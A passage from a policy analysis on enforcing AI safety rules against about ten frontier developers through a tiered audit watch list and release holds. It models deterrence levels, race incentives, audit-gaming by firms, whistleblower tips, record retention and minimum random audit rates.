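| 0 | 3 | 30% | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 22% | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 13% | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | 0% | No |

Three violators on the watch list are enough to stop enforcement against the other seven developers. Enforcement resumes when the regulator releases one of the three, which has a 58% chance of happening in any given year, so the gap lasts a year or two.

Reserving one audit a year for developers off the list fixes this. Each of those seven developers then has a 14% chance of being audited, and the three on the list share two audits. Everyone complies, because a listed developer that waits longer for its audit also bears the listing cost for longer. Under these assumptions, even listing all ten developers wouldn't cause the collapse that Harrington's two tiers suffered in the earlier example, which had no listing cost.

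But with three developers listed, the average stay rises from four years to six, and with all ten it would be 13. No government would hold up releases by its whole AI industry for 13 years. The regulator would have to take developers off the list without auditing them, and then the list would stop working. Audit capacity is the limit when listing imposes no burden, but here the limit is how many companies officials are willing to hold back at the same time.

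### Developers in a race

A company in a race may not care what happens to it in three years. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which the first to finish wins a large prize and a company that cuts corners risks being caught at each step. If a developer thinks there is a 50% chance each year that the race will end, its β drops from 0.9 to 0.45. The S needed for full compliance with perfect audits then rises from 1.7c to 7.1c, a hold of seven months a year.

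Release holds have an advantage over fines here because the cost of a hold rises with the value of a lead. If a month's lead becomes worth $10 billion instead of $1.8 billion, breaking the rule saves more, but a month's hold also costs more, so the ratio of S to c stays the same. A fine set in dollars would shrink by about four-fifths relative to the savings from breaking the rule.

This fails if a single month decides the race. A developer that expects to win this spring by skipping a test won't mind a hold next year, however long. No scheme that relies on later consequences can deter it, so the regulator has to act before the release.

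### Violations that nobody can undo

A similar problem arises if a single violation could cause a catastrophe. Suppose the list works very well and each developer has a 99% chance of complying in any given year. The chance that at least one of the ten commits a violation is still about 10% within a year and 63% within ten years. Students in Cason and Gangadharan's experiment broke the rule 15% of the time even when complying was obviously better.

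Breaches of some rules matter more than breaches of others, so the government could treat the rules differently. It could check every major release in advance for the few dangers that nobody could reverse, and use tiers for everything else, such as keeping test records, reporting incidents and protecting model weights from theft. If the advance checks were fairly shallow, CAISI could cover two major releases a year from each of ten developers at its recent pace of roughly two evaluations a month. But these checks wouldn't cover models that a developer uses only internally, and the deep audits are meant partly to find dangerous internal use.

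### Learning from ten developers

With ten developers and two audits a year, a regulator completes only ten audits in five years. If all ten come back clean, the results are consistent with a violation rate as high as 26%, or 52% if auditors miss half of all violations. The regulator couldn't tell from its own results whether the watch list was working, nor could it measure m or α.

Sending two auditors to the same company would help estimate m. Suppose one finds six faults and the other finds five, with three in common. The second auditor found half of the first one's faults, so it presumably finds about half of all faults. That puts the total at about ten, of which the first auditor missed four. This only works if the auditors search independently. If some faults are easy for everyone to find, the overlap will be large and the estimated total too low.

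Having few developers also helps, because a regulator of ten companies can study each one's release schedule and finances and could tailor the length of a hold to each. Regulators of thousands of factories have to rely on averages, which caused much of the trouble with hidden compliance costs.

### Developers that learn the rules

Burnat and Davidson's benchmark shows how a predictable watch list can fail. A company reports a safety measure in each of 12 rounds. The auditor checks rounds 4 and 8, and if the reported figure is off by more than four percentage points, it checks every round from then on. A company that always overstates its figure by five points is caught in round 4, but one that knows the schedule reports truthfully in rounds 4 and 8, overstates the rest, and never triggers the extra checks. It gets away with more misreporting than it would under a plain schedule of four audits,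 because the watch list has fewer routine audits.

Keeping the audit rounds secret largely solved this. When the auditor drew four rounds at random and didn't reveal them, it caught the company in every run, usually within the first few rounds. Burnat and Davidson tested the secret draw without the escalation, but there is no obvious reason the two wouldn't work together. They also found that a company could hide the overstatement by reporting on a smaller sample, which widened the margin of error the auditor allowed. With a minimum sample size, the auditor caught this too.

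Clear rules can also encourage firms to operate just inside the legal limit. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates 80 firms that learn by trial and error. Replacing ambiguous rules with machine-readable ones raised the share of firms just inside the limit from 37% to 41%, and harm to consumers rose too. Randomizing audits and adding a trigger for visible harm, with no more audits overall, cut the harm index from 0.202 to 0.177. Most of that reduction came from the trigger, since raising the number of audits by a third without it left the index at 0.196. The simulation's parameters aren't based on any industry, so the numbers aren't forecasts, but they suggest that a watch list should respond to bad outcomes as well as to failed checks against a written framework.

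A developer can also try to avoid the regulator's notice altogether. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that newer methods could let companies train frontier models on scattered hardware instead of in one large, visible data center. A list with harsh consequences gives them more reason to do so.

### Officials who flinch

Holding back a leading company's products for months would anger its customers, its investors and probably the government that counts on it to stay ahead of foreign rivals. If developers therefore expect the regulator to go through with a listing only half the time, S has to double to about 3.5c. Raising S makes officials even more reluctant to list a company. A two-week hold that always follows a failed audit deters more than a four-month hold that officials impose one time in ten.

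That favours modest, automatic consequences. With perfect audits, a two-week hold for each year on the list is enough to enforce any rule whose violation saves up to about eight days. At m = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the limit falls to three or four days. Violations that save more time would need a different instrument.

The US record so far shows unpredictability more than timidity. *Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, criticises the administration for lifting its export restrictions on Anthropic without explaining the decision or saying what had changed to make the model safe, and questions whether it would have treated another company the same way. A developer that suspects favouritism has less reason to comply, because a friendly relationship might protect it when a clean record does not. The NRC's practice of fixing the tier by published rules and explaining each exception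 would help, as would giving officials a reason to enforce. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) uses a game-theory model in which companies, users and regulators all adapt to what benefits them, and finds that the regulators' own incentives matter too.

### Tips, old records and a floor

With two audits a year shared among the ten developers, each missing half of all violations, a developer that breaks a rule has a 10% chance of being caught that year. Better evidence would be a cheaper way to reduce the listing cost than extra auditors. The next table starts from the imperfect audits above, keeps u at 0.25 and changes one thing at a time.

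| Change | Listing cost S needed per year |
| --- | --- |
| None (m = 0.5, α = 0.05) | 3.9c |
| Staff expose a violation, with evidence, 10% of the time | 2.6c |
| Automated checks reduce the miss rate to 20% | 2.3c |
| Each audit also covers the two previous years | 1.7c |

Whistleblowers raise the yearly risk of discovery from 10% to 19%. Developers off the list would then comply at an S of only 1.9c, but those already on it would cheat, because a smaller burden makes release from the list worth less. The 2.6c in the table is needed for both groups to comply. Rivals have a motive to send false tips, so a tip should lead to an audit and never directly to a listing. ARI's for-cause examinations would work this way.

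Incident reports can trigger audits too, but what counts as an incident varies. The European Commission considers serious cybersecurity breaches reportable even though the AI Act's wording leaves room for doubt, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that neither the Commission's guidelines nor the code of practice is binding. A developer could reasonably contest being listed because of a report it didn't think it had to file. The exemption for prompt reporters matters more with ten developers than with thousands of plants, because losing one developer's honest reports would remove a large share of the information about incidents.

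*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that automated checks raise detection at almost no extra cost. They suit rules where compliance can be checked from digital records, such as whether a test ran before a release or who had access to model weights. They are much less useful for judging whether the test was any good.

Using old records saves the most, at least in theory. The 1.7c figure assumes that a later audit has a new chance of catching what an earlier one missed, which is optimistic if the same auditor returns with the same methods. Developers would have to keep test results and access logs for three years, and the regulator would have to treat missing records as a violation. The regulator could also ask developers to deposit a digital fingerprint of each file when they create it, which would reveal any later change without the regulator having to hold the confidential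 file.

Developers with clean records still need audits. They may be the ones hiding things best, and Burnat and Davidson's schedule-aware company had a perfect record. The simplest way to set a minimum audit rate is to draw two developers at random every year from everyone off the watch list, including those audited the year before. Each then has at least a 20% chance of an audit every year, even just after a clean one. A given developer would still have a one-in-three chance of going five years without an audit. A five-year limit would prevent longer gaps, but a developer approaching it would know that an audit was coming.
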